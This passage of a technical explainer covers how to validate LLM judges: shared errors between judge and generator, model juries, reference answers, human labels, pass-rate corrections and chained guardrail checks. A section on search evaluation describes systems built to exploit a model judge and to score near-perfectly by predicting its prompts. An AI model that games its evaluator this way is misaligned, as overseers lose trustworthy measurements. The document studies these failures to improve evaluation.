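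The researchers picked Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so in about 50%. That baseline is high because it allows for shared habits, such as grading more strictly than people do. For a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, the observed figure was 86.5% and the expected figure 48%.

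The 96% figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Where several people had graded the same text, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Some of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable grades, or the human graders may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The sample also contains only Jev's most confident errors. When all of Jev's errors on the seven sets are counted, the language models repeated them 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected.

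### Accuracy matters more than the model family

Two models can miss the same error because their mistakes are correlated or because each model is wrong fairly often. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. The individual error rates would have produced 9.3% if the errors had been independent, so correlation added only 4 points.

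Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but barely changed the rate of joint misses. The comparison used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and joint misses were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, joint misses were slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Joint misses for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of model matters far more than its family.

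These results suggest that the company should not replace an accurate judge with a less accurate one just because it comes from a different developer. However, the models judged ready-made claims and answered without reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text another wrote.

They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. A developer asks two models about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. On three of the collections, this method found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers after the correction for saying yes. It can't find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Two judges that both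 accept a 30-day notice period as correct could easily pass this test.

### Language models as validators of a grammar test

Shared errors can also distort the tests that researchers use to measure models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) examines tests made of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar or usage. The writer of each pair labels one sentence as better, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence a higher probability. Some labels are bad because native speakers don't share the writer's preference. For example, only half of the people asked preferred "James is pleasant to flee from" to "James is apt to flee from". Test makers usually ask people to find the badly labeled pairs, and Tang and Qu investigated whether language models could do it instead.

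The study used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. A pair counted as badly labelled if half or fewer of the people chose the intended sentence. By that measure, 19 English pairs (5.5%) and 112 French pairs (6.6%) were badly labelled.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna validated every pair in two ways. In forced choice, they picked the sentence they judged better, and a pair was flagged if they picked the unintended one. In rating, they scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged if the intended sentence didn't score higher. The researchers compared the models with panels of one, three and five people, using the judgments of the remaining people as the standard. The table shows the English results.

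| Validator | Agreement with the majority of people | Badly labelled pairs found | Flagged pairs that were badly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.869 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Five people | 0.934 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemini, forced choice | 0.953 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Claude, forced choice | 0.940 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna, forced choice | 0.937 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.949 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
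| Gemini, rating | 0.901 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Claude, rating | 0.827 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 0.812 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

In forced choice, every model agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, yet found fewer than half as many bad labels as one person. Both results are possible because most labels are good. A validator that always sided with the author would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and find no bad labels. Rating found more of the bad labels but also flagged many good ones.

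The English results on bad labels are uncertain because there were only 19 such labels. The gap was much smaller in French, where the models found 38% to 46% of the bad labels in forced choice and one person found 50%. People may also reject a label because of their dialect, so a pair counted as badly labelled isn't always faulty.

### The effect on test scores

Tang and Qu then measured how removing the pairs a model flags affects test scores. They tested 10 small open models on both languages. They filtered mainly with Gemini's ratings because Gemini had the best balance of precision and recall in English.

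Among pairs whose labels people supported, the tested models were 18.9 points less accurate on those the filter flagged than on the rest, so the filter was removing good questions that the models tended to get wrong. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. This made all the models look better but hardly changed their order, so the test could still rank them.

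For example, in one French pair, 11 of the 12 people preferred a sentence with the word *copinages* to the same sentence with *plugs*. Six of the seven model validators flagged the pair, and only two of the 10 tested models preferred the sentence people chose. Deleting the pair would hide a real difference between the models and speakers of Quebec French.

Any validator may flag questions that are hard for everyone, since the pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the tested models. But the gap was 5 to 19 points larger for all seven model validators. In French, the models also scored 3.4 points higher on the test filtered by Gemini than on the one filtered by people, but in English there was no difference.

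The researchers repeated the experiment in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance. The flagged pairs were again harder, by 13.4 points, but removing them raised scores by only 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The difference between pairs flagged by models and pairs flagged by one person was also less certain. Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, but did not test this explanation.

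### When a model supplies the labels

A judge can look better than it is if a model labeled its test data. Suppose the judge misses 20 of 100 bad outputs, so its true recall is 80%. The model that labels the outputs also misses 20, and neither model rejects a good output. The judge's measured recall then depends on how many misses the two models share.

| Bad outputs that both models miss | Judge's true recall | Judge's measured recall |
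|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 80% | 100% |

Eighty outputs are labelled bad. If the judge's errors are independent of the labelling errors, the judge catches 64 of the 80, so its measured recall is correct, but it also catches 16 bad outputs that were labelled good, and these count as false blocks. If the errors are identical, the judge agrees with every label and appears perfect.

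Kim and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the key had wrong.

Training judges on labels from models can also make them more alike. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label some examples, though Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't determine how many. If the company then tested the Decider against labels from the same OpenAI model, good agreement might partly reflect mistakes that the Decider had learned from it. Labels from people avoid this circularity, provided the people don't simply approve a model's suggestions.

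### Juries of models

A jury takes the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges each missed 10% of bad outputs independently, the majority would miss only 2.8%. But suppose 5% of bad outputs mislead every language model and each judge independently misses another 5%. The majority of three then misses about 5.8%, and adding more judges cannot bring this below 5%.

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested a jury of three model judges on a medical task. Four models answered 16 messages written as if by people with psychosis. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it validated the user's delusion, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model judges answered the same questions.

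The jury's kappa with the people's final verdicts was 0.74. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. The jury nearly matched its best member and beat its members' average of 0.66. A jury is therefore useful to a company that doesn't know which judge is best, but a company with enough human labels to find out could use Gemini alone and pay for one verdict instead of three. The study was small, with 448 judgments, and the two people had no clinical training.

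Larger juries don't seem to solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the nine did:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

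The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The jury was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar collections, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, although nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Human annotators disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" are probably readings that many people also hold. A jury may do better where the correct answer is clear.

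Some earlier studies found that juries did better than single judges. Kohli argues that a well-known study, by Verga and colleagues (2024), compared the jury with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. The other experiments in this section fit this explanation. No jury in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests was clearly more accurate than the best judge, and in the English grammar test a majority vote of three models found fewer bad labels than Claude did alone.

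### When checking is easier than producing

One reply to the circularity argument is that a model can recognize a mistake it would have made. This is plausible when checking an answer takes less work than finding one, as with the satisfiability problems on which reflection worked well. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar advantage for checking in difficult mathematics. Three models judged each step of their own solutions, and their verdicts were right more often than the steps were. Accepting every step would have made the verdicts right exactly as often as the steps, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

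The advantage is smaller when the generator is strong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. Judges caught a far smaller share of strong generators' errors than of weak generators' errors. A judge's ability to solve problems helped most on problems of medium difficulty. It made little difference on easy problems, and on the hardest ones better solvers often weren't better judges.

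The company should therefore retest the judge when it upgrades the generator. The new model may make fewer errors, but the judge will probably miss a larger share of them. This can happen even if the judge and the generator share no false beliefs, because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

Checking a fact is easier than recalling it mainly when a model has partly learned the answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it, and more training usually closed the gap. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with real facts. They recognized some older share prices and basketball scores that they couldn't recall, but they could neither recognize nor recall many lottery numbers.

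When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If a company shortened its notice period from 30 days to 14 and a model judge learned both figures in training, the judge might pass a draft with the outdated figure, even though it would have written 14 days itself.

### When the judge has the evidence

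Another way to break the circle is to give the judge information that doesn't depend on either model's beliefs, such as the customer's contract.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on finding unsupported claims, first without the source text and then with it. Their balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of good outputs passed) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing would give 0.5. Even the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive judge without it, which cost at least ten times as much.

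In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The generator was given three passages but replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The generator had the same passages in this case, so evidence can help a judge even when it isn't new. It should help more when the generator never saw it, because the judge can then correct the generator's guesses. But both models could still misread an unclear contract clause in the same way. The wrong evidence can also increase false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document, the judge raised about 21 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12 without any document.

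A judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text preserved 98% of the recall, so the company could supply the cancellation clause instead of the full contract, if it can reliably find that clause.

A judge without the evidence can make answers worse if the generator acts on its comments. In a test with explicit instructions, such as limits on length, the generator's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them using comments from a judge that couldn't see the task, they met only 70%. The revised answers met 87% when the generator was told only to revise, and 90% when it was given a correct list of the unmet requirements.

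### What a fresh context can remove

A judge that starts a new conversation doesn't see the generator's earlier reasoning, so that reasoning can't bias it toward accepting an early mistake. This helps if the mistake began in the conversation, for example because the generator misread a number and kept using it, but not if the mistake comes from a false belief that the model learned in training.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's reviews of its own work in the same conversation and in a new session. The model had written 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors. Its average F1 was 27.1% in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could be due to chance. The new session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh context.

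A different model found partly different errors. In one set of reviews, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two new sessions with Claude found 42.7%. Neither model found the other 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The formula for joint misses gives a correlation of about 0.31.

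Part of the gain probably came from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Combining it with Claude was not significantly better than using GPT-5.4 twice. Song also couldn't check Claude's reviews against the original output, because the records contained only transcribed results. A program rather than a person decided which errors each review had found.

The planted errors also differ from the ones that make the circularity argument worrying. Claude inserted them on purpose and recorded the correct answers, so they don't come from false information stored in its parameters, which a new session of the same model would share.

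## Validating a judge against something other than a model

A judge may share the generator's mistakes, and approval from another model is weak evidence that it doesn't. Comparing the judge's verdicts with something that doesn't depend on a model's opinion gives stronger evidence. The table lists five such standards for comparison, each of which becomes less independent if a model does part of the work.

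| Anchor | What it can establish | Where a model may re-enter |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | How often people agree with the judge on similar outputs | A model proposes the labels and people approve them |
| Reference answers | Whether an output agrees with a known answer | A model writes the answer or decides whether the two match |
| Executed tests | Whether a program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A model writes the tests |
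| Authoritative records | Whether a figure matches the company's records | A model picks the figure out of the text |
| Formal proof | Whether a statement follows from given rules | A model translates the rules or the statement into logic |

### Human labels

A developer can't learn how accurate a judge is from its verdicts alone. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. KR-20, a reliability statistic that measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20. Only the comparison with the correct verdicts showed that the judge was lenient. It accepted 10.4%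 of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

For most outputs the correct verdict has to come from people, though models are sometimes used instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement figures for 54 directories of code. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those scores labeled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, this means that for most of the test set the figures measure agreement between one model and another.

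Having people correct a model's labels takes less work than having them label from scratch, but *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that it leads people to approve labels without checking them. An employee who sees "follows_policy" next to a draft may agree without opening the customer's contract. The company can reduce this risk by recording the employee's verdict before showing the judge's.

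People also disagree with each other, even on questions that have definite answers. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three marks for each of 1,200 model answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. Although the markers had the correct solution, all three gave the same definite mark to only 54% of the answers. The researchers excluded another 14% as ambiguous, which probably makes the judges they tested look better than they would in live use, where they also have to judge ambiguous outputs.

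Another difficulty is that people's criteria change as they read outputs, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call criteria drift. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), they watched nine professional developers use EvalGen, a program that helps people build checks for model output. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out those criteria. Some went back and changed earlier grades.

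Suppose an employee starts with the rule "no promises of a refund" and then reads a draft that tells the customer, "We usually refund people in your position." The employee now has to decide whether that counts as a promise, and the decision may affect drafts already passed. Early and late labels then follow different rules. The company could have employees read a first batch to settle the criteria, then label everything again. We can't tell how common this drift is from nine people working on one task, and relabeling won't end it if a new generator produces wordings nobody has considered.

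### Reference answers

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Five of the six then acted as judges, using no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human marks when the judges graded one answer at a time.

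| Judge | Had the judge answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human-written reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had got wrong. A correct reference removed most of that weakness. It also mattered more than the size of the judge, since Qwen with a reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one. The kappas on the failed questions are imprecise (GPT-4o's have a margin of about 0.14), but the gaps are much larger. Newer judges can answer more questions, so they should be weak on fewer outputs, but those outputs will be the hardest to check.

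The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. A company can therefore let a model draft its reference answers if someone checks each one. Skipping this check is risky. When the researchers reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, they found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

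A judge may also disregard its reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges detect a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly anyway. That helped in their experiment, but it would do harm if the contract in the prompt gave a 14-day notice period and the judge strongly favored 30 days.

### Executed tests and authoritative records

Running a program against tests shows whether it gives the expected results for those inputs, without relying on a model's judgment of the code. But if a model writes the expected results, faulty programs can pass, as some did in the Reflexion experiments.

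In EvalGen, a model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge, while the user grades outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the user's grades. But a user may grade only a handful of outputs, and a check that matches the grades on five outputs can easily misjudge the next one.

For the telephone company, the best evidence about a notice period is the customer's contract. A program can look up the period there and check that the figure in the draft matches. But the record may be out of date, and a model usually has to find the figure in the draft first. Suppose the contract sets a 14-day notice period, but the email mentions a 14-day cooling-off period and a 30-day notice period. The model might extract the 14, and the draft would pass despite the error. The company can avoid extraction by having a program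 insert the notice period into the email.

### Formal checks that start from a translation

A formal proof shows that a statement follows from a set of rules with certainty that no judge can offer, provided the rules and the statement are the right ones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing services, sells a check of this kind. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it works as follows:

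1. The customer uploads a document, such as an employee handbook. Language models extract its rules and a list of variables and write them in formal logic.
2. The customer reviews the rules and tests them.
3. When a generator produces a response, language models translate the response into values for those variables.
4. Software for logical reasoning determines whether the values are consistent with the rules. It returns a finding such as VALID or INVALID with the rules that support it.

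The service doesn't block anything, so the customer's own program has to act on the finding.

Suppose the company's handbook gives a notice period of 14 days for monthly contracts, and the draft tells a customer with one to give 30. If the models translate both sentences correctly, the service will prove that they contradict each other. But if the handbook specifies 14 working days and the extracted rule leaves out "working", the service will prove statements about a rule the company doesn't have.

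A response can also be VALID because the rules lack a variable for a fact that matters. In an example from AWS, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

AWS has added several safeguards against bad translations. A report scores how well the extracted rules cover the document and links each rule to the sentences it came from, so a person can compare them. AWS uses multiple models for the translation into logic, and customers can test the rules and the translation separately. Since November 2025 the service can also generate the test questions and answers (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). A customer who accepts the generated rules and tests without reading either has no independent evidence that the rules match the handbook.

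The announcement also advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is a best-case figure for correct responses, so it doesn't show how many wrong ones pass.

Mathematics has the same gap. A proof checker such as Lean can reject every faulty proof, but it can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the question someone asked in English.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

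Human labels can also correct a judge's statistics. Every output that a judge passes is either a good one that it passed rightly or a bad one that it missed, so:

observed rate = true rate × pass rate on good outputs + (1 − true rate) × pass rate on bad outputs

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − pass rate on bad outputs) / (pass rate on good outputs − pass rate on bad outputs)

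Suppose the judge passes 80% of the company's drafts. On drafts that people labeled, it passed 95% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The true share of good drafts is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%.

| Of 1,000 drafts | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Bad | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The correction shows that about 69 of the 800 passed drafts are bad, but not which ones, because it uses only totals and all 800 drafts have the same verdict. The count is enough for a manager who wants to know whether the drafting system is improving, but it doesn't protect a customer who receives one of the 69.

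The formula also assumes that the judge's two pass rates still apply. Suppose the company installs a new generator whose mistakes are harder to spot, so that the judge passes 45% of its bad drafts. If the share of good drafts falls to 70%, the judge still passes 80% of all drafts (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45). With the old rates, the formula still gives 77%, so nobody will notice the decline.

Changing the judge's instructions has a similar effect. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking edits to a judge's criteria could preserve its results on standard benchmarks while reducing its accuracy on the intended task by up to 27.9%.

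A judge's error rates can even differ within one study. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, using six kinds of prompt. An automatic scorer flagged responses for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 2.6% of acceptable responses to one kind of prompt and 33.3% of those to another. These rates come from small samples, so the differences could be due to chance.

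The correction was so uncertain that it was almost useless. The scorer had found 11.3 percentage points more unsupported claims under one prompt than under another. Correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference labels also came from a language model, so even a precise correction would only have adjusted the scorer's results to match another model's judgments.

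*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can divide the outputs into groups with different rates. For example, the company could treat refund emails and technical questions as separate groups, but it would need labels for good and bad drafts in each.

### What 20 bad outputs can show

The 30% miss rate in the worked example is an estimate. If people labeled only 20 bad drafts and the judge passed 6 of them, the true rate could be much lower or higher. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample.

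| Bad drafts labeled | Missed by the judge | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

A judge that catches all 20 could still miss about one bad draft in six. With 6 misses, putting the ends of the interval into the correction formula gives a true share of good drafts between 65% and 81%, even if the other two rates are exact.

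Collecting more bad drafts can be slow. If 1% of drafts are bad, people have to read about 2,000 random drafts to find 20 bad ones. Reading only the drafts that the judge rejected is quicker, but it can't reveal any bad drafts that the judge passed. A second model could select some of the passed drafts for people to read, but it would leave out mistakes that both models accept.

People may also fail to recognize a bad output. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues found that both models and crowdworkers had difficulty spotting poor texts, though the models did better overall. An employee with the contract is a better reference than a crowdworker without it for testing whether a judge can catch a wrong notice period.

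### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge could reduce this labor if people labeled a few outputs and the judge labeled thousands. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much this can save. They combine the two kinds of label as follows, counting a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0:

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on many outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled outputs

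If a judge passes 80% of 10,000 drafts, and people pass 3 percentage points fewer than the judge does on a labeled sample of 200, the corrected pass rate is 77%. Running the judge on more drafts makes the 80% more precise. The 3-point correction still depends on 200 human labels, and it is noisy if the judge and the people often disagree.

The best version of this method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Its benefit has a ceiling:

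savings factor ≤ 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. A factor of 2 means that 500 human labels with the judge are as informative as 1,000 without it. The researchers proved that no unbiased method can do better under their assumptions. They also proved that r² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The factor therefore can't exceed 2, however many verdicts the judge gives.

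Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 drafts are good and a judge classifies 90% of all the drafts correctly. In the best case, its 100 errors are all good drafts that it rejects, and it catches all 100 bad ones, so half its rejections are mistakes. This gives an r² of 0.44 and a savings factor of 1.8. If it instead makes 50 errors of each kind, r² is 0.20 and the factor is only about 1.25. Measuring the judge's errors takes nearly as much work as measuring the generator's.

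The proof assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is right on average. The condition on accuracy matters most in practice. If 80% of the company's drafts are good and the judge is right 95% of the time, the judge makes far fewer errors than the generator and, by the formula, can cut the labeling by a factor of at most 4. If the generator improves until 98% of its drafts are good, the same judge can at best halve the labeling.

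In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. A judge can also save more labels when checking an output is much easier than producing it. The theorem concerns only the number of labels needed to estimate an average, so a judge that saves few labels may still be worth using to block bad emails.

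Using the judge's verdicts without correction is worse, especially for comparing strong models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge is and sometimes when the judge is wrong. Every extra correct answer then contradicts the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. Soboroff (2025) similarly argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that when a model writes the answer key, the test can't measure performance better than that model's.

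### When the system adapts to its judge

Search evaluation provides an example of tested systems that use the same kind of model as the judge. In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems, collected passage rankings from many systems. People assessed the results, and so did UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade each passage for relevance. The two methods ordered the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 5.5% of the pairs were reversed. Other researchers concluded that the tool could replace human assessors.

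Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. Tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems, where small differences matter most. That low value may be partly noise, because people had judged only 27 queries. But Xu, Gaur and colleagues, in *The Progress Illusion*, also found that model judges agree poorly with people when the systems being compared are similar in quality.

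One entry in the TREC test was designed to exploit the judge. Its makers collected passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade and reorder them. The entry came fifth according to the model judge and 28th according to people.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system reordered its results using UMBRELA's grades. The systems' scores from human assessors improved, so the judge was useful as a component, but it became a much poorer measure. Tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and it was −0.40 among the top five, with 7 of the 10 pairs reversed. The model judge gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, but people scored them between 0.68 and 0.72. This was an extreme case, since the systems used the same grades that the judge later used to score them.

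Dietz's later paper *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, an older keyword-based search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search method.

Human-written answer keys help only while the tested system can't obtain or guess them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 19 requests for written reports. For each request, people had listed, without help from a model, the questions a good report should answer, and a model judge checked how many of those questions each report covered. The researchers' own system began by generating likely questions, some of which matched the human list. They found that a system could achieve near-perfect scores if it had, or could predict, the judge's prompts or the list of questions. They tested this by giving their system the exact list, so the result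 shows the most that guessing could achieve.

If the telephone company's engineers adjust the generator's prompt so that more test emails pass the judge, the company should keep some labeled emails hidden from the engineers and have people label a random sample of new drafts after each major change. Dietz recommends fresh human labels in every round of evaluation, because a judge that agreed with human labels on last year's systems may not agree with them on systems that have since adopted the judge's methods.

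## Chaining checks and retrying until one passes

A company that runs several checks on the same output must decide how to combine their verdicts, what to do when a check gives no verdict, and whether the generator may try again after a rejection.

### Cheap checks first

Developers usually run pattern and schema checks before a judge, because those checks cost almost nothing. If the pattern check blocks 10% of the telephone company's drafts, the company makes 10% fewer judge calls. This order also keeps account numbers out of the judge's prompt, which matters if another company runs the judge. Running all the checks at once would be faster, but the company would pay for a judge call on every draft.

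The order of the checks doesn't change which drafts the chain blocks, as long as any check can block a draft and all of them examine the same text. Order does matter when a step changes the text. Guardrails AI, a company that makes software for validating outputs, offers an option that repairs an output with fixed rules, validates it again, and has the model generate a new one only if the repaired output fails. A program could use this to mask an account number before the judge checks the email. Any check that ran before the repair has to run again, because it examined the unrepaired text.

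Reflection fits best after a check has flagged a draft, since revising every draft can spoil more good ones than it repairs.

### How combining rules change the errors

Suppose a pattern check misses 40% of bad drafts and blocks 2% of good ones, while a judge misses 10% and blocks 5%. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad drafts missed | Good drafts blocked |
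|---|---|---|
| Pattern check alone | 40% | 2% |
| Judge alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either check may block | 4% | 6.9% |
| Both must reject before the chain blocks | 46% | 0.1% |

If either check can block a draft, a good draft has to pass both. Assuming the checks' errors are independent, 93.1% of good drafts do (0.98 × 0.95) and the other 6.9% are falsely blocked. Even without independence, the false-block rate must be between 5% and 7%. The 4% miss rate is much less certain, and could be anywhere from 0% to 10% depending on how often both checks miss the same bad draft.

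False blocks add up quickly in a long chain. Ten independent checks that each block 2% of good drafts would together block 18% of them. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of programs that verify citations, found a similar problem in AI agents that search several databases. The agents flag a citation as soon as one database doesn't contain it, which catches more invented citations but also flags more real ones.

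A company can also put several criteria into one judge's prompt. *Output guardrails* (2024), a record of a design decision for the British government's chatbot GOV.UK Chat, compares this with calling the judge separately for each criterion. Separate calls make it clearer which rule an answer broke, but they are slower and more expensive. The developers chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had shown good accuracy in their tests, although they worried that a long prompt with many criteria might fail. The record doesn't give error rates for either design.

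### Rules that tighten and judges that overrule

In Temporal's sample program, a fixed rule can change a judge's verdict from "safe" or "review" to "block", but can't change "block" to anything else (third row of the table). A draft that contains a forbidden string is therefore blocked even if its text leads the judge to approve it. But the judge also can't correct the rule's false blocks. For example, a rule that forbids all email addresses will block a reply that gives the company's own support address, even if the judge correctly rates the reply "safe".

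A judge that can overrule the rule could release that reply. If the judge reviews only the drafts that the rule blocked, the chain matches the fourth row of the table, with very few false blocks and many misses. This arrangement worked for the hybrid mathematics verifiers because their rules almost never accepted a wrong answer. If the judge instead makes the final decision on every draft, the rule has no effect on the outcome.

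The company can choose for each rule whether a match is final or goes to a model judge. A full card number that passes the Luhn test breaks the privacy policy whatever the rest of the email contains, so a match on that rule should be final. The word "guarantee" near "refund" is only a reason for suspicion, and a judge given the refund policy can decide whether the sentence makes a promise. When the regular expression and the judge disagree and the stakes are high, a person can decide.

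### When a check gives no verdict

A check can time out, lose its connection or return something unreadable. A chain that lets the output through when this happens fails open, and one that blocks the output fails closed.

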